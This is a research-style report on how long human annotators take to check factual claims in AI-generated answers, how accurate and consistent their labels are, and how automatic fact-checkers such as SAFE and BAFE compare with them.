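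Medical claims took longer still. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems can answer health questions as well as Cochrane reviews, which gather the studies on a clinical question, weigh their quality and draw a conclusion. Two medical doctors each labelled 248 facts, and a third settled their disagreements. The doctors reported spending about six minutes per fact.

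The doctors had two tasks. For 129 facts from the AI systems' answers, they went through the full Cochrane review to see whether it supported or contradicted the fact. For 119 facts from the reviews' conclusions, they only had to see whether a paragraph written by an AI system contained the same information. In both tasks, they copied out a supporting excerpt and wrote a short justification. Six minutes is the average across both tasks combined, so checking a fact against a full review probably took longer.

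*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest times. Its test set has 944 claims, each a whole sentence, from 20 deep research reports. Outside experts, who were doctoral students with publications in the relevant field, wrote research questions in their own specialties and then checked the reports they felt most confident about. The work took them and the team's own annotators more than 400 hours in all, or at least 25 minutes per claim. At the outside experts' average pay of about $30 an hour, that is roughly $13 per claim.

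Those 25 minutes cover four rounds. The experts worked alone in the first round, and in the later rounds they reconsidered claims where an AI agent disagreed with the current label. Huang and colleagues give a breakdown for part of the data, in which the first round took 65.5% of the time. If the same share holds for the whole set, a first check took about 17 minutes per sentence. Individual claims could take hours, because the evidence was scattered across technical papers.

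| Material | Unit checked | Evidence | Time per unit and annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers | fragment of a sentence | Wikipedia passages supplied | 10 seconds |
| Biographies | atomic fact | Wikipedia | 16 seconds |
| Answers about Japanese rumours | self-contained claim | up to ten web pages collected in advance | 3 minutes |
| Health conclusions | self-contained medical fact | one review or one paragraph supplied | 6 minutes |
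| Deep research reports | whole sentence | scientific literature, which the expert searches | about 17 minutes (first round) |

These figures are not equally reliable. The first is a rough working rate, the fourth is the doctors' own estimate, and the last depends on an assumption about how the hours were distributed. The sentences from the research reports were also harder to check than average, because Huang and colleagues picked important claims that were likely to be wrong. At two claims per sentence, which is typical of factual text, 17 minutes per sentence is eight or nine minutes per claim, not far above the doctors' six.

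### Why the times differ so much

The studies differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show how much each difference affects the checking time. The rounds of the DeepFact study allow a better comparison because the same experts checked the same reports repeatedly. They worked on 621 claims in the first round and on 361, 247 and 182 in the next three. Calculated from each round's share of the hours, the time per claim fell to about 55% of its first-round level in the second round and to about 30% in the third and fourth.

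From the second round on, the experts had an AI agent's verdict and its reasons, so the agent had already done much of the searching. This suggests that finding the evidence is a large part of the work. But by then the experts also knew the reports and the literature better, and the data can't separate the two effects.

Supplying the evidence doesn't make a check quick if the evidence is long. The doctors knew exactly which review to consult and still needed minutes. What helps in that case is to check many claims against the same source. If reading the source takes *r* minutes, judging and recording each claim takes *j* minutes, and the annotator checks *g* claims against that source, the time per claim is

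*m* = *r* / *g* + *j*.

If a review takes 20 minutes to read and each fact takes another 4 minutes to judge, checking ten facts takes an average of 6 minutes each, while checking only one takes 24. For this reason, Jung and colleagues had up to ten facts from one answer checked against the same review. Min and colleagues did the same with their three biographies per person. In both studies, checking one claim on its own would have taken longer than the reported average.

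Medical facts also take more thought to judge. One is that antibiotics do not meaningfully shorten longer-term symptoms in children with acute upper respiratory infections or acute rhinosinusitis, compared with placebo. According to the review, people who took antibiotics for the common cold did no better than those on placebo in cure or persistence of symptoms. Both doctors accepted this as support, and one noted that the results apply to children as well as adults. A reader without medical training could find that passage just as easily but would struggle to tell whether the two statements are about the same thing.

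Checking claims can require very narrow expertise. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning was often slower, and made more errors, when checking a report on systems that look up documents before they answer, even though both topics belong to language model research. People who had worked on the right topic but since moved on could also struggle, because the literature had changed. The team chose current doctoral students partly because more senior researchers were often less familiar with fine details.

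Record-keeping also adds time, though none of the studies measured it separately. Copying a web address and a passage into a form probably takes longer than the ten seconds the MUCH annotators spent on an entire claim. These records let later users of the labels see the evidence for a verdict and correct the verdict if the evidence was weak.

It is also hard to show that evidence is absent. An annotator checking a date of birth can stop after finding a sentence that confirms it, but has to decide when to give up if nothing turns up. Most of the studies limit the search with a rule. Min and colleagues confined it to Wikipedia, and the MUCH annotators had to label anything unverifiable as incorrect. Dentan and colleagues had tried a neutral label for MUCH but dropped it because it caused most of the disagreements.

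In the Japanese study, annotators read at most the set of ten pages and stopped once they could decide, so a verdict of "not enough information" normally meant reading all ten. This was the final label for 29% of the claims. A claim could get it only if none of the three annotators had found evidence that settled it, so all three had normally read every page for these claims.

Annotators needed a special rule for claims that something did not happen, such as the claim that the Japan Meteorological Agency had not announced that extreme heat would begin in April 2024. Agencies don't list the announcements they haven't made, so if none of the collected pages mentioned such an announcement, the annotators labelled the claim supported and noted why. This limits the amount of checking, but it means that an announcement's absence from ten pages can count as proof that it was never made.

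The DeepFact experts had no fixed set of pages to search. Under the definitions they used, a sentence is supported only if sources back every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. So even after finding a paper that confirms a sentence, an expert still has to look for papers that contradict it. In the biography study, by contrast, one clear passage in Wikipedia was normally enough.

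### What it costs to check one answer

The time needed for a whole answer is

*T* = *S* + *n* × *m* × *k*,

where *S* is the time for splitting the answer into claims, *n* the number of claims, *m* the time one annotator needs per claim, and *k* the number of annotators who check each claim. Multiplying *T* by the hourly wage gives the cost.

Take an answer with 35 claims, about as many as ChatGPT's biographies had in 2023, and leave out the splitting for now:

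| Time per claim | One annotator | Three annotators | Wages for one annotator at $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 6 minutes | 18 minutes | $2.40 |
| 20 seconds | 12 minutes | 35 minutes | $4.90 |
| 3 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes | 5 hours 15 minutes | $44 |
| 6 minutes | 3 hours 30 minutes | 10 hours 30 minutes | $88 |

The first two rows apply when an annotator can check every claim against an encyclopedia article that is already open. The third applies when someone has already collected the web pages. The last requires specialists, and a doctor's time normally costs more than $25 an hour. Even the $44 in the third row is low compared with the Japanese study, where checking 35 claims would have cost $88 with one annotator and $263 with three.

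The time spent splitting an answer into claims matters only when checking them is quick. A program does most of the splitting for little money. Jung and colleagues paid 13 cents to split a paragraph-long conclusion into facts, after moving the simpler steps to a smaller model. None of the studies reports how long people need to correct such a split. If correcting took five seconds per claim, the 35 claims would take about three minutes, which would increase the time in the first row by half and the time in the third by less than 3%.

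Averages can also mislead when one claim is much harder than the others. If 34 of the 35 claims take 20 seconds each and the last takes an hour, the total is 71 minutes, six times the figure in the table. An annotator with only 12 minutes can check the easy claims but has to guess at the hard one, which may well be the most likely to be wrong.

Checking every sentence of a long report takes too long in most circumstances. At 17 minutes per sentence, an expert would need more than 40 hours, a full working week, to check the 150 or so sentences in a 3,000-word report. The true figure may be lower, since many sentences are easier to check than those in the DeepFact sample. But Huang and colleagues also noticed that their annotators' attention faded over long sessions, so the labels would probably get worse towards the end of a week of continuous checking. They had their experts check about 40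 sentences per report, which would still take 11 hours at the same rate.

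## How accurate are the labels people produce?

Most studies that pay people to label claims report how often two annotators agreed, but not how often their labels were correct. Agreement is easier to measure because it only requires a second person to label some of the same claims. Measuring accuracy requires claims whose correct label somebody already knows, which are much harder to find.

### How often annotators agree

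Min and colleagues gave a tenth of their biography tasks to two checkers, who chose the same label for 96% of InstructGPT's facts, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of Perplexity AI's. If these tasks had the same mix of labels as the rest, chance alone would produce agreement of about 39%, 45% and 55%, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, would be roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. By this measure, Perplexity AI's biographies were the hardest to label. Perplexity AI often copied subjective passages from Wikipedia, and people disagree about whether a source "supports" praise.

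Min and colleagues also sorted disagreements by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different readings of the fact | 21% | Chadwick Boseman "was a producer" (he produced one music video) |
| Subjective statement | 21% | Boseman became "an African American pioneer" |
| Mistake by an annotator | 21% | Jack Leach bats left-handed, as a table in the article on the England cricket team records |
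| Likely, but not stated outright | 16% | Leach "has since become" an England Test player (he is one, but since when is unclear) |
| Depends on how strict the annotator is | 11% | A building was Edmonton's first with a LEED green-building certificate (Wikipedia says the first with LEED Gold) |
| Wikipedia contradicts itself | 5% | Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See in 2008 or 2009 |
| Two people with similar names | 5% | Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso |

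The percentages are rough, as they are consistent with a sample of only 19 disagreements, in which 21% is four cases. About 70% of the disagreements were debatable, meaning two careful people could read the same article and choose different labels. More time to search would not settle these cases because annotators would need a rule, for instance on whether one music video makes somebody a producer.

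Mistakes seem to have been rare. The checkers disagreed on 12% of Perplexity AI's facts. If a fifth of those disagreements were mistakes, one of the two checkers was wrong on about 2.5% of the facts, or a little over 1% per checker. This estimate leaves out mistakes that both made, but a separate check gives a similar figure. Min and colleagues reread 30 of Perplexity AI's facts labeled "not supported" and found three labels wrong. One of the three was for the fact that Zamfir Arbore had been on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*, which Wikipedia mentions in its article on the paper but not in its article on Arbore. Since about 12% of Perplexity AI's facts were labeled "not supported", an error rate of one in ten again comes to about 1% of all its facts. Each estimate rests on three or four cases.

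Other people have agreed much less often on similar material. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two graduate students independently labeled 200 claims sampled from the FACTSCORE dataset and agreed on 73%. If both called about the same share of the claims true, they would agree on at least 50% by chance, so their kappa was at most 0.46. If both called 80% of the claims true, it was only 0.16. Min and colleagues' checkers were experienced fact-checkers with detailed guidelines, which may explain much of the gap, though the two studies differed in other ways too.

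Trained people also disagreed about health conclusions. Two doctors labelled facts for Jung and colleagues, after the team had written guidelines and tried them out over several rounds. The doctors agreed 69% of the time when they checked an AI system's facts against a full Cochrane review (kappa 0.52), and 83% of the time when they checked whether an AI system's paragraph contained a fact from the review's conclusions (kappa 0.66). Jung and colleagues regard this agreement as comparable to that in earlier work, and note that some expert disagreement reflects legitimate differences in background.

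Agreement puts a ceiling on accuracy. If every claim has exactly one right label, at least one of two annotators is wrong whenever they disagree. With an agreement rate *A*, their average accuracy is therefore at most

1 − (1 − *A*) / 2.

| Annotators and task | Agreement | Highest possible average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers, InstructGPT's biographies | 96% | 98% |
| Fact-checkers, ChatGPT's biographies | 90% | 95% |
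| Fact-checkers, Perplexity AI's biographies | 88% | 94% |
| Doctors, facts against one paragraph | 83% | 92% |
| Graduate students, biographical claims | 73% | 87% |
| Doctors, facts against a full review | 69% | 85% |

The rate at which annotators agree doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because two annotators who always agree can both be wrong every time. The maximum accuracy it implies also means little for debatable claims, which have no single right label.

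Agreement rates also depend on which claims the researchers picked. For its own audit, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* drew 300 claims in equal numbers from four groups: supported and relevant, supported and irrelevant, unsupported and relevant, and unsupported and irrelevant. Two of its authors labelled them independently. According to the paper, agreement on such a balanced sample is not the same as agreement on all claims. For example, ordinary answers may contain far fewer irrelevant claims, and if annotators disagree mostly about those, the sample understates how consistent they are on ordinary answers.

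### Finding the evidence and judging it

Niwa and colleagues checked their labels for Japanese answers by having two new annotators relabel 50 claims. The annotators did not have to search for evidence, because they received the passage on which each original verdict was based. Both new labels matched the original for 94% of the claims. This is higher than most of the rates above, even though three labels had to match instead of two.

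The doctors' results show the same pattern, and the comparison is cleaner because the same two people did both tasks. They agreed less when the evidence was somewhere in a full review than when it was in a single paragraph. The review task had three possible labels (supported, contradicted and not supported) and the paragraph task had two, but kappa, which partly adjusts for this difference, shows the same gap.

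Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in finding the right evidence. But the 94% probably overstates how easy the rest of the task is. Fifty claims is a small sample. The annotators' guidelines also called for an evidence passage only when a claim was supported or refuted, so we can learn little from the test about the 29% of claims for which nobody had found enough information. Someone given only one passage also can't notice when a different page contradicts it.

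Niwa and colleagues' rule for merging the three original labels also guards mainly against failed searches. If one annotator found evidence for or against a claim and the other two reported too little information, the rule used the label from the one who found evidence. A majority vote applied only when one annotator called a claim supported and another called it refuted. If each annotator independently overlooks existing evidence 20% of the time, all three overlook it in 0.8% of cases (0.2³), whereas a majority vote would miss it in about 10%. But when there is no evidence to find, one annotator's mistake can decide the label. If each annotator independently misreads an irrelevant page as proof 5% of the time, at least one of the three does so in about 14% of cases.

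People can miss errors even when they have the evidence in front of them. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) started from DeFacto, a dataset in which people had explained the errors in summaries of given documents. The paper turned those explanations into a list of 1,627 errors. A language model then suggested more, and the authors reviewed each suggestion. This raised the total to 2,131, so the human annotations had missed at least 504 errors, or 24% of those now known. The authors dropped another 181 examples because they couldn't decide whether the model's suggestions were right.

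The difference from the Japanese result is probably due to how each task was set up. An annotator who judges one claim against one passage has to take a position on that claim. Someone who looks for errors in a whole text reports only what stands out, and so misses plausible errors. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who marked errors in whole answers, also reported too few. Splitting an answer into claims adds work, but it forces annotators to consider every statement.

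### Experts tested on known answers

Huang and colleagues measured accuracy directly by hiding claims with known answers, which they call "micro-gold", among the sentences that doctoral students were checking. The sentences came from reports on the students' own research questions. The micro-gold claims made up a quarter of all items, and about four in five of them were unsupported. The students knew that some items were tests and that full pay depended on passing them, but they didn't know which ones.

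To make an unsupported item, the team took a real sentence from a report and added a type of error they had seen deep research models make. Some errors concerned sources, such as swapping the names in a sentence that credited Guo and colleagues with one finding about antibiotic resistance genes (ARGs) and Forsberg and colleagues with another. Others distorted the analysis, such as changing "about one ARG per 1,000 bacterial cells" to one in every 300. Others overgeneralized. A study of Duolingo users had found that perseverance was one of several factors linked to better listening scores, and the altered sentence called it the primary factor.

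This method lets people without specialist knowledge write the test, since they only have to confirm that their own change made the sentence wrong. For the supported items, the team chose narrow, cited statements, such as a specific statistic. A language model checked that the cited source backed each statement, and a person then confirmed it.

Working without assistance, the experts labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, even though they reported high confidence in their answers and spent an estimated 17 minutes per sentence. The same experts reached 90.9% after reviewing the verdicts of successive AI agents, so the claims were possible to settle.

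The experts labeled 87 of the 143 hidden claims in the test set correctly (60.8%). This score mostly reflects how well they detected errors, because 120 of the claims were altered sentences, so it doesn't show that 39% of expert labels are wrong in general. An annotator who marked every claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%. The experts caught 64 of the 120 errors (53%) if they got all 23 supported claims right, and 87 (73%) if they got all 23 wrong. They therefore missed somewhere between a quarter and a half of the planted errors.

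In a more ordinary mix, the same experts would probably have scored higher. Among the test claims that nobody had altered, 27% were unsupported. Suppose the experts had accepted 21 of the 23 supported claims and caught 66 of the 120 errors, which also adds up to 87. At those rates, their accuracy on the unaltered mix would be

0.73 × 21/23 + 0.27 × 66/120 = 0.82.

That split is a guess, but it shows how people could score about 60% on the hidden claims and about 80% on real ones. They would still be weak at detecting errors, which matters more to anyone who relies on the labels to find out what a report got wrong.

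Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. Swapping two citations leaves a sentence that reads as smoothly as before, which could make the error harder to catch than a typical model error, but a false number may be easier to check than a vague overstatement. The study can't show which effect is stronger. Its supported items were deliberately simple, so they give little evidence of how often experts reject a true but complicated claim.

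The sample of people is small too. The test set contains 15 reports, and each expert chose three, which implies five experts in five different fields. One weak annotator could have lowered the total noticeably. If all 143 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. The real margin is probably larger, because answers from the same person about the same report are not independent.

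The test's answer key looks sound. About a month later, Huang and colleagues showed the experts the hidden claims and explained how they had made them, and the experts agreed with 99.3% of the intended labels. This is weaker evidence than a blind check would be, because people who have just seen the answer are likely to accept it. Still, the experts could have defended their original verdicts and almost never did.

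### Fatigue and deference

In their pilot, Huang and colleagues noticed that attention faded after the first several claims of a report. They give no error rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. In response, they limited the number of sentences per report and let the experts jump from each claim to its place in the text, and save their work and return later.

Fatigue would reduce label accuracy most in answers that become less accurate towards the end. In Min and colleagues' biographies, Wikipedia supported fewer of the later facts, so an annotator who works from top to bottom meets more errors as their attention declines. Shuffling the claims would spread the effect of fatigue evenly, but it would also make the answer harder to follow, and many claims only make sense in context.

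The pilot also raised doubts about second opinions. When the second annotator's specialty was even slightly different, that person often deferred to the first or settled on the same superficial reading. Agreement then goes up without any gain in accuracy. For example, if two people would agree on 73% of claims when working independently, and the second instead copies the first on 30% of them, the observed rate is

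0.30 + 0.70 × 0.73 = 0.81.

A reader would trust these labels more than the independent ones, even though they contain less information. Hiding the first annotator's label prevents copying, but two people with the same gap in their knowledge can still make the same mistake. In narrow research fields, a second annotator with full expertise may be impossible to find.

### Errors in published test sets

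Researchers have also found wrong labels by looking at claims where a good automatic checker disagrees with a published answer key. Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval, an AI agent that searches the web and reads whole documents, ran it on three existing test sets, and had people review disputed labels.

SciFact, from 2020, pairs scientific claims with abstracts of papers that support or refute them. The agent's verdict matched the label for 159 of 188 claims (84.6%). For 12 of the other 29, the abstract did not justify the label. For example, the claim that the gene *CHEK2* is not associated with breast cancer was labeled as supported. The abstract reported no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but estimated a higher risk for a rare mutation, with wide uncertainty.

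Experts then compared the agent's reasoning with the original label's on the other 17 claims, without knowing which was which. They preferred the agent's on four and the original label's on six, and couldn't decide on seven. Huang and colleagues applied the agent's rate of four in ten decided claims to all 17, and also credited it with the 12 badly evidenced claims. This brought its total to 178 out of 188, or 94.7%.

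That estimate depends on how the unclear cases are counted. A label can be right even if the abstract doesn't justify it, so poor evidence for the label doesn't prove that the agent's verdict is correct. If only the four claims that experts decided in the agent's favour are added to its correct answers, its accuracy is 86.7%. If the 12 badly evidenced claims and the seven undecided ones are left out of the test, it is 96.4%.

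Some labels had become outdated. According to one, ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. That label correctly reflected the study supplied with it, but later studies with longer follow-up reported a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A checker that searches today's literature may therefore be marked wrong for relying on the newer studies.

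On Factcheck-Bench, which consists of claims from language models' answers to general questions, the agent disagreed with 36 of 200 labels. Huang and colleagues reviewed the disputes themselves and raised the agent's estimated accuracy from 82.0% to 93.0%, which corresponds to settling 22 disputes in its favour. In the paper's appendix, however, they attribute 32 of the 36 disputes to faulty or ambiguous labels, which would give an accuracy of 98%. Some disputes were hard to settle because the test set includes no written reasons for its labels.

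One disputed claim, that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy, is marked false in the answer key, which is hard to defend. Another claim marked false calls China's Olympic success since the 1980s "remarkable", which is an opinion. A third disputed claim says that Lawson was first established in 1975. That is true of the Japanese convenience store company, but the brand goes back to an American dairy store in 1939, so the right label depends on which Lawson the answer was about.

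ExpertQA produced the most disputes. It contains model answers to questions written by experts, with each sentence rated for correctness. Huang and colleagues took 100 sentences rated "definitely correct" and 100 rated "definitely incorrect", and the agent disagreed with 90 of the 200 ratings. Fourteen of the disputed sentences, such as a suggestion that the user narrow down the question, made no factual claim. New experts relabelled 30 of the other 76 without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the agent on 28. But they were allowed to use search engines and language models, so they may have repeated some of the agent's mistakes. The sample contained equal numbers of the two ratings, so its dispute rate doesn't apply to the whole dataset.

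*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) applied a similar method to a larger collection of 1,749 items from several fact-checking test sets. It used disagreements between models and human labels to select 344 items for review by hand. The review attributed 68 of the disagreements to errors by the models. The other 276 items, about 16% of the collection, had labels that were wrong or open to dispute.

All of these audits are biased because they reviewed only items where a model disagreed with the label. Such a review can raise the model's score but never lower it. Where the model agreed with a wrong label, the label stayed in the answer key and still counted as correct. The audits therefore understate the number of wrong labels and may overstate the checker's accuracy. Reviewing a random sample of undisputed labels would show how common these shared errors are, but reviewers would have to check many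 correct labels to find them.

An imperfect answer key makes good checkers hard to tell apart. If a share *e* of supported/unsupported labels is wrong, and a checker with true accuracy *a* makes its errors independently of those in the key, its measured accuracy is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

With 10% of the labels wrong, a perfect checker scores 90%, one that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. On a test of 200 claims, the margin of error on each score is about 5 points, more than the 4 points between one checker and the next. A checker that shares the annotators' mistakes scores higher than these figures, and can outscore a more accurate one.

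## Do automatic checkers with web search beat human annotators?

Automatic checkers have beaten crowdworkers who had little time but lost to trained fact-checkers. Against students and other non-experts, the results are closer, and neither side consistently wins. The results depend heavily on who the annotators were and whether they and the checker were answering the same question.

### GPT-4 against crowdworkers

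In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) studied how a model's size affects its accuracy, using GPT-4 to count the factual errors in its answers. To check whether these counts were reliable, they compared them with counts made by people.

The open model Falcon-40B-instruct answered 100 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Crowdworkers from the recruitment site Prolific, who earned $15 to $18 an hour, counted the factual errors in each answer. GPT-4 also counted the errors, without any search. It was told that eloquent answers can still contain many errors, and was asked to write an analysis before giving its count.

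One side might count a garbled sentence as one error and the other as two, so the team compared only whether each side had found any error in an answer. The two sides agreed on 61 of the 100 answers, which is little better than chance. The team had picked Falcon because GPT-4 found errors in about half of its answers, and when one side reports an error half the time, the other would agree with it 50% of the time by guessing. Cohen's kappa is therefore about 0.22.

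Mitchell and colleagues then carefully labelled 30 of the 39 disputed answers and agreed with GPT-4 on 23 of them (77%). The standard error is 7.8 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 93%. They also had an interest in the outcome, since their other results relied on GPT-4's counts, and they do not report hiding the source of each label.

### From disputes to error rates

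An answer either contains a factual error or doesn't, so exactly one side is right in every dispute. Call the agreement rate *A*, the share of disputes that the checker wins *w*, and the share of items on which both sides give the same wrong label *s*. Then

human error rate = (1 − *A*) × *w* + *s*

checker error rate = (1 − *A*) × (1 − *w*) + *s*

With *A* = 0.61 and *w* = 0.77, the crowdworkers were wrong on 30% of the answers plus *s*, and GPT-4 on 9% plus *s*. The gap is 21 points whatever *s* is, but how good either side was depends on *s*. Mitchell and colleagues relabelled only disputed answers, so their data leave it open:

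| Answers that both sides got wrong (*s*) | Crowdworkers' error rate | GPT-4's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 9% |
| 5% | 35% | 14% |
| 20% | 50% | 29% |

The middle row shows what we would expect if the crowdworkers and GPT-4 made mistakes independently. (Solving *h*(1 − *g*) = 0.30 and *g*(1 − *h*) = 0.09 gives a human error rate *h* of 0.35 and a GPT-4 error rate *g* of 0.14.) Shared mistakes are probably more common than that, because crowdworkers and a model that can't search both have trouble noticing an obscure false statement. But *s* can't be very large, since the crowdworkers in the last row are no more accurate than a coin flip.

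GPT-4 won the disputes by 23 to 7, but the crowdworkers made more than three times as many mistakes only if they and GPT-4 never made the same mistake. Shared mistakes lower the ratio, to 2.5 in the second row of the table and 1.7 in the last.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used a more careful version of this design. Where a model disagreed with the published label, experts relabelled the item, working in shuffled order and without seeing either label. Hiding the labels stops experts from favouring a side. Where the model agreed with the published label, the study kept that label as correct. Keeping agreed labels sets *s* to zero, however, so both error rates come out too low if the model and the original annotators ever made the same mistake.

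The crowdworkers also had a difficult task. They judged whole answers, in which people tend to overlook plausible errors, and Mitchell and colleagues describe these workers as "time-limited". People who check an answer claim by claim might do much better.

### Right on average, wrong on single facts

Min and colleagues compared a checker with stronger annotators, the freelance fact-checkers who had labelled the biographies in their study. They built an automatic version of FACTSCORE to avoid paying $4 per biography. InstructGPT splits each biography into facts, and a search component picks five passages from the person's Wikipedia article. A language model then reads each fact with the passages and answers "True" or "False".

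Some versions add another test, in which a second model hides each word of the fact in turn and estimates from the passages how likely that word is. These versions accept a fact only if it passes the first test and the average likelihood is high enough.

The aim was to estimate a model's average score, and a checker can do that well while mislabelling many facts. Each unsupported fact that it accepts raises the score, and each supported fact that it rejects lowers it:

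estimated score = true score + (unsupported facts accepted − supported facts rejected) / all facts

If the two kinds of mistake are equally common, they cancel out. Two versions of the checker show this for ChatGPT's biographies, which scored 58.3% with the human annotators:

| Version | Estimated score | F1 for finding unsupported facts | Facts mislabelled (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, both tests | 58.7% | 70.5% | about 24% |
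| ChatGPT, "True or False" only | 65.1% | 80.2% | about 15% |

F1 here combines the share of rejected facts that the annotators also rejected with the share of the annotators' rejections that the checker found. It is possible to work out the last column from it. About 41% of the facts were unsupported, and the share mislabelled is

(share the checker rejects + share truly unsupported) × (1 − F1).

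The LLaMA version's score is almost exactly right, so it must have rejected about as many facts as the annotators did. In every 100 facts, it wrongly accepted about 12 and wrongly rejected about 12. The ChatGPT version wrongly accepted about 11 and wrongly rejected only 4, so it was more accurate on single facts, but its score was further off.

The mistakes don't reliably cancel out. The same LLaMA version scored Perplexity AI's biographies at 61.6%, almost ten points below the annotators' 71.5%. Rankings are more reliable. Min and colleagues used both versions to score biographies written by 12 models and by people, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99. A checker can therefore help a developer compare the accuracy of two models even if it is little help to a reader looking for the sentence that is wrong.

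Min and colleagues also examined 30 facts on which the ChatGPT version had contradicted the annotators. The annotators were wrong about one of them. If the 15% of facts mislabelled in the table is taken as the rate of disagreement, the annotators' error rate is about 0.5% plus *s*, and the checker's is about 14.5% plus *s*. The authors were again the judges, and this time they had paid for the human labels they were judging. Still, the annotators' 29 to 1 result is far better than the crowdworkers' 7 to 23 loss to GPT-4.

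In 21 of the 30 cases, the five passages contained no direct evidence for or against the fact. An annotator could read the entire article and follow its links, whereas the checker saw only a few paragraphs. In another five cases, irrelevant passages led the model to the wrong verdict, and it gave the right one when it received only the relevant passage. Models can also rely on stereotypes. Several versions accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although he is a Canadian architect according to Wikipedia.

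### How SAFE works

Since most of these mistakes came from missing evidence, a natural remedy is to let the checker search more widely. SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, does this with Google. It works through an answer in five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts, using FACTSCORE's instructions.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone. "She began teaching there in 1903" becomes "Marta Lindqvist began teaching at Lund University in 1903".
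3. It drops facts that are irrelevant to the request, a step that some later versions omit.
4. It writes a search query for each remaining fact, and a program sends the query to Google and keeps the top three results. The checker does this five times per fact by default.
5. It decides whether the results support the fact.

In the version that Huang and Chen built on this design, the model is given its earlier queries and their results before it writes the next one. In principle, this lets it try a different kind of query when the first search fails, as a person would. But SAFE reads only the snippets, the short excerpts that Google shows under each link, and doesn't open the web pages.

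Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that SAFE took 28.7 minutes and $0.49 to check one answer when it handled one step at a time. The biographies in their test averaged 44 facts, so if the timed answers were similar, each fact took about 39 seconds and cost about 1.1 cents. Min and colleagues' human fact-checkers cost about 12 cents per fact, which at their hourly pay implies roughly 17 to 28 seconds of work. A program can check many facts at once, so its running time matters less than its price, which is about a tenth of the human fact-checkers'.

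### Testing SAFE on equal terms

SAFE's developers reported that it sometimes outperformed non-expert human annotators, according to *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025). *VeriScore* points out that this evaluation used only the biographies from FACTSCORE. The human labels for those biographies are an awkward standard for judging a checker that searches the web.

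The human annotators labeled each fact by whether Wikipedia supports it, while SAFE looks for support anywhere online. If a fact is true but missing from Wikipedia, such as one about Hibo Wardere's memoir, an annotator who follows the instructions labels it "not supported", and a checker that finds it elsewhere labels it "supported". Both labels are correct under their own rules, but a referee who searches the whole web will count the annotator's as a mistake.

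This mismatch could easily produce more apparent human errors than the annotators actually made. They labelled 32% of all ChatGPT's facts, relevant or not, "not supported". When Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 such facts, they found support for three. If one in ten is typical, a rough estimate is that 3% of all facts would look like human errors for this reason alone. The real figure is probably lower, because the 30 facts concerned little-known people, but the annotators' actual mistakes seem to have affected only about 1% of the facts.

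The term "non-expert" doesn't suit these annotators well either, since Min and colleagues had hired and tested them as fact-checkers.

Zhao and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, in which people and SAFE answered the same question. They took 18 biographies by three models, containing 786 facts, and three university students judged every fact with the whole internet at their disposal. The students first had 40 minutes of training and a practice round of 50 facts. All three gave the same label to 685 facts (87%), and the majority decided the rest. Zhao and colleagues then compared three checkers with the majority's labels. One of them, BAFE, was their own:

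| Checker | Evidence | Agreement with the students | Minutes per answer | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTSCORE's | one Wikipedia article | 70.0% | 0.7 | $0.02 |
| SAFE | five Google searches per fact | 84.5% | 28.7 | $0.49 |
| BAFE | one Wikipedia article, then one Google search if needed | 89.3% | 7.2 | $0.07 |

FACTSCORE's checker did worst largely because it read a single article. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected the statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which appears in the article on the film but not in the one on Flaherty.

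SAFE agreed with the students less often than they agreed with one another. Whenever the vote was split, one of the three possible pairs still agreed, so the average pair of students gave the same label to

(685 + 101/3) / 786 = 91%

of the facts. A fourth student would probably have come closer to the majority than SAFE did. BAFE nearly reached the level of the students.

The majority of the three students could have been wrong on some facts, and SAFE would then have been marked wrong for a correct answer. SAFE disagreed with the majority on 122 facts and would have to be right on more than half of them to be more accurate than the majority. In that case, at least two of the three students would have made the same mistake on about 8% of all facts. That seems unlikely, because Zhao and colleagues reviewed 50 facts on which the students had disagreed with each other and attributed only 24%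 of the disagreements to annotation errors. At that rate, one student's error caused a split vote on about 3% of all facts, and two students should make the same error less often than one does.

SAFE also appears to have been wrong in the two cases that Zhao and colleagues describe. It rejected the statement that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. His Wikipedia article describes a stage career that began in 1964, but the search snippets contained little more than his date of birth and some film titles. The other case involved the correct claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. SAFE's searches kept returning the same snippet, which had "75 wins & 50 nominations" just before the words "Academy Awards", and it concluded that the film had 50 Oscar nominations.

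More searching therefore doesn't guarantee better evidence. BAFE found the right number of nominations with one query per fact, reading the titles as well as the snippets of the top five results. Biographies suit BAFE, however, because it checks the person's Wikipedia article first. Its lead over SAFE might shrink on subjects without their own article.

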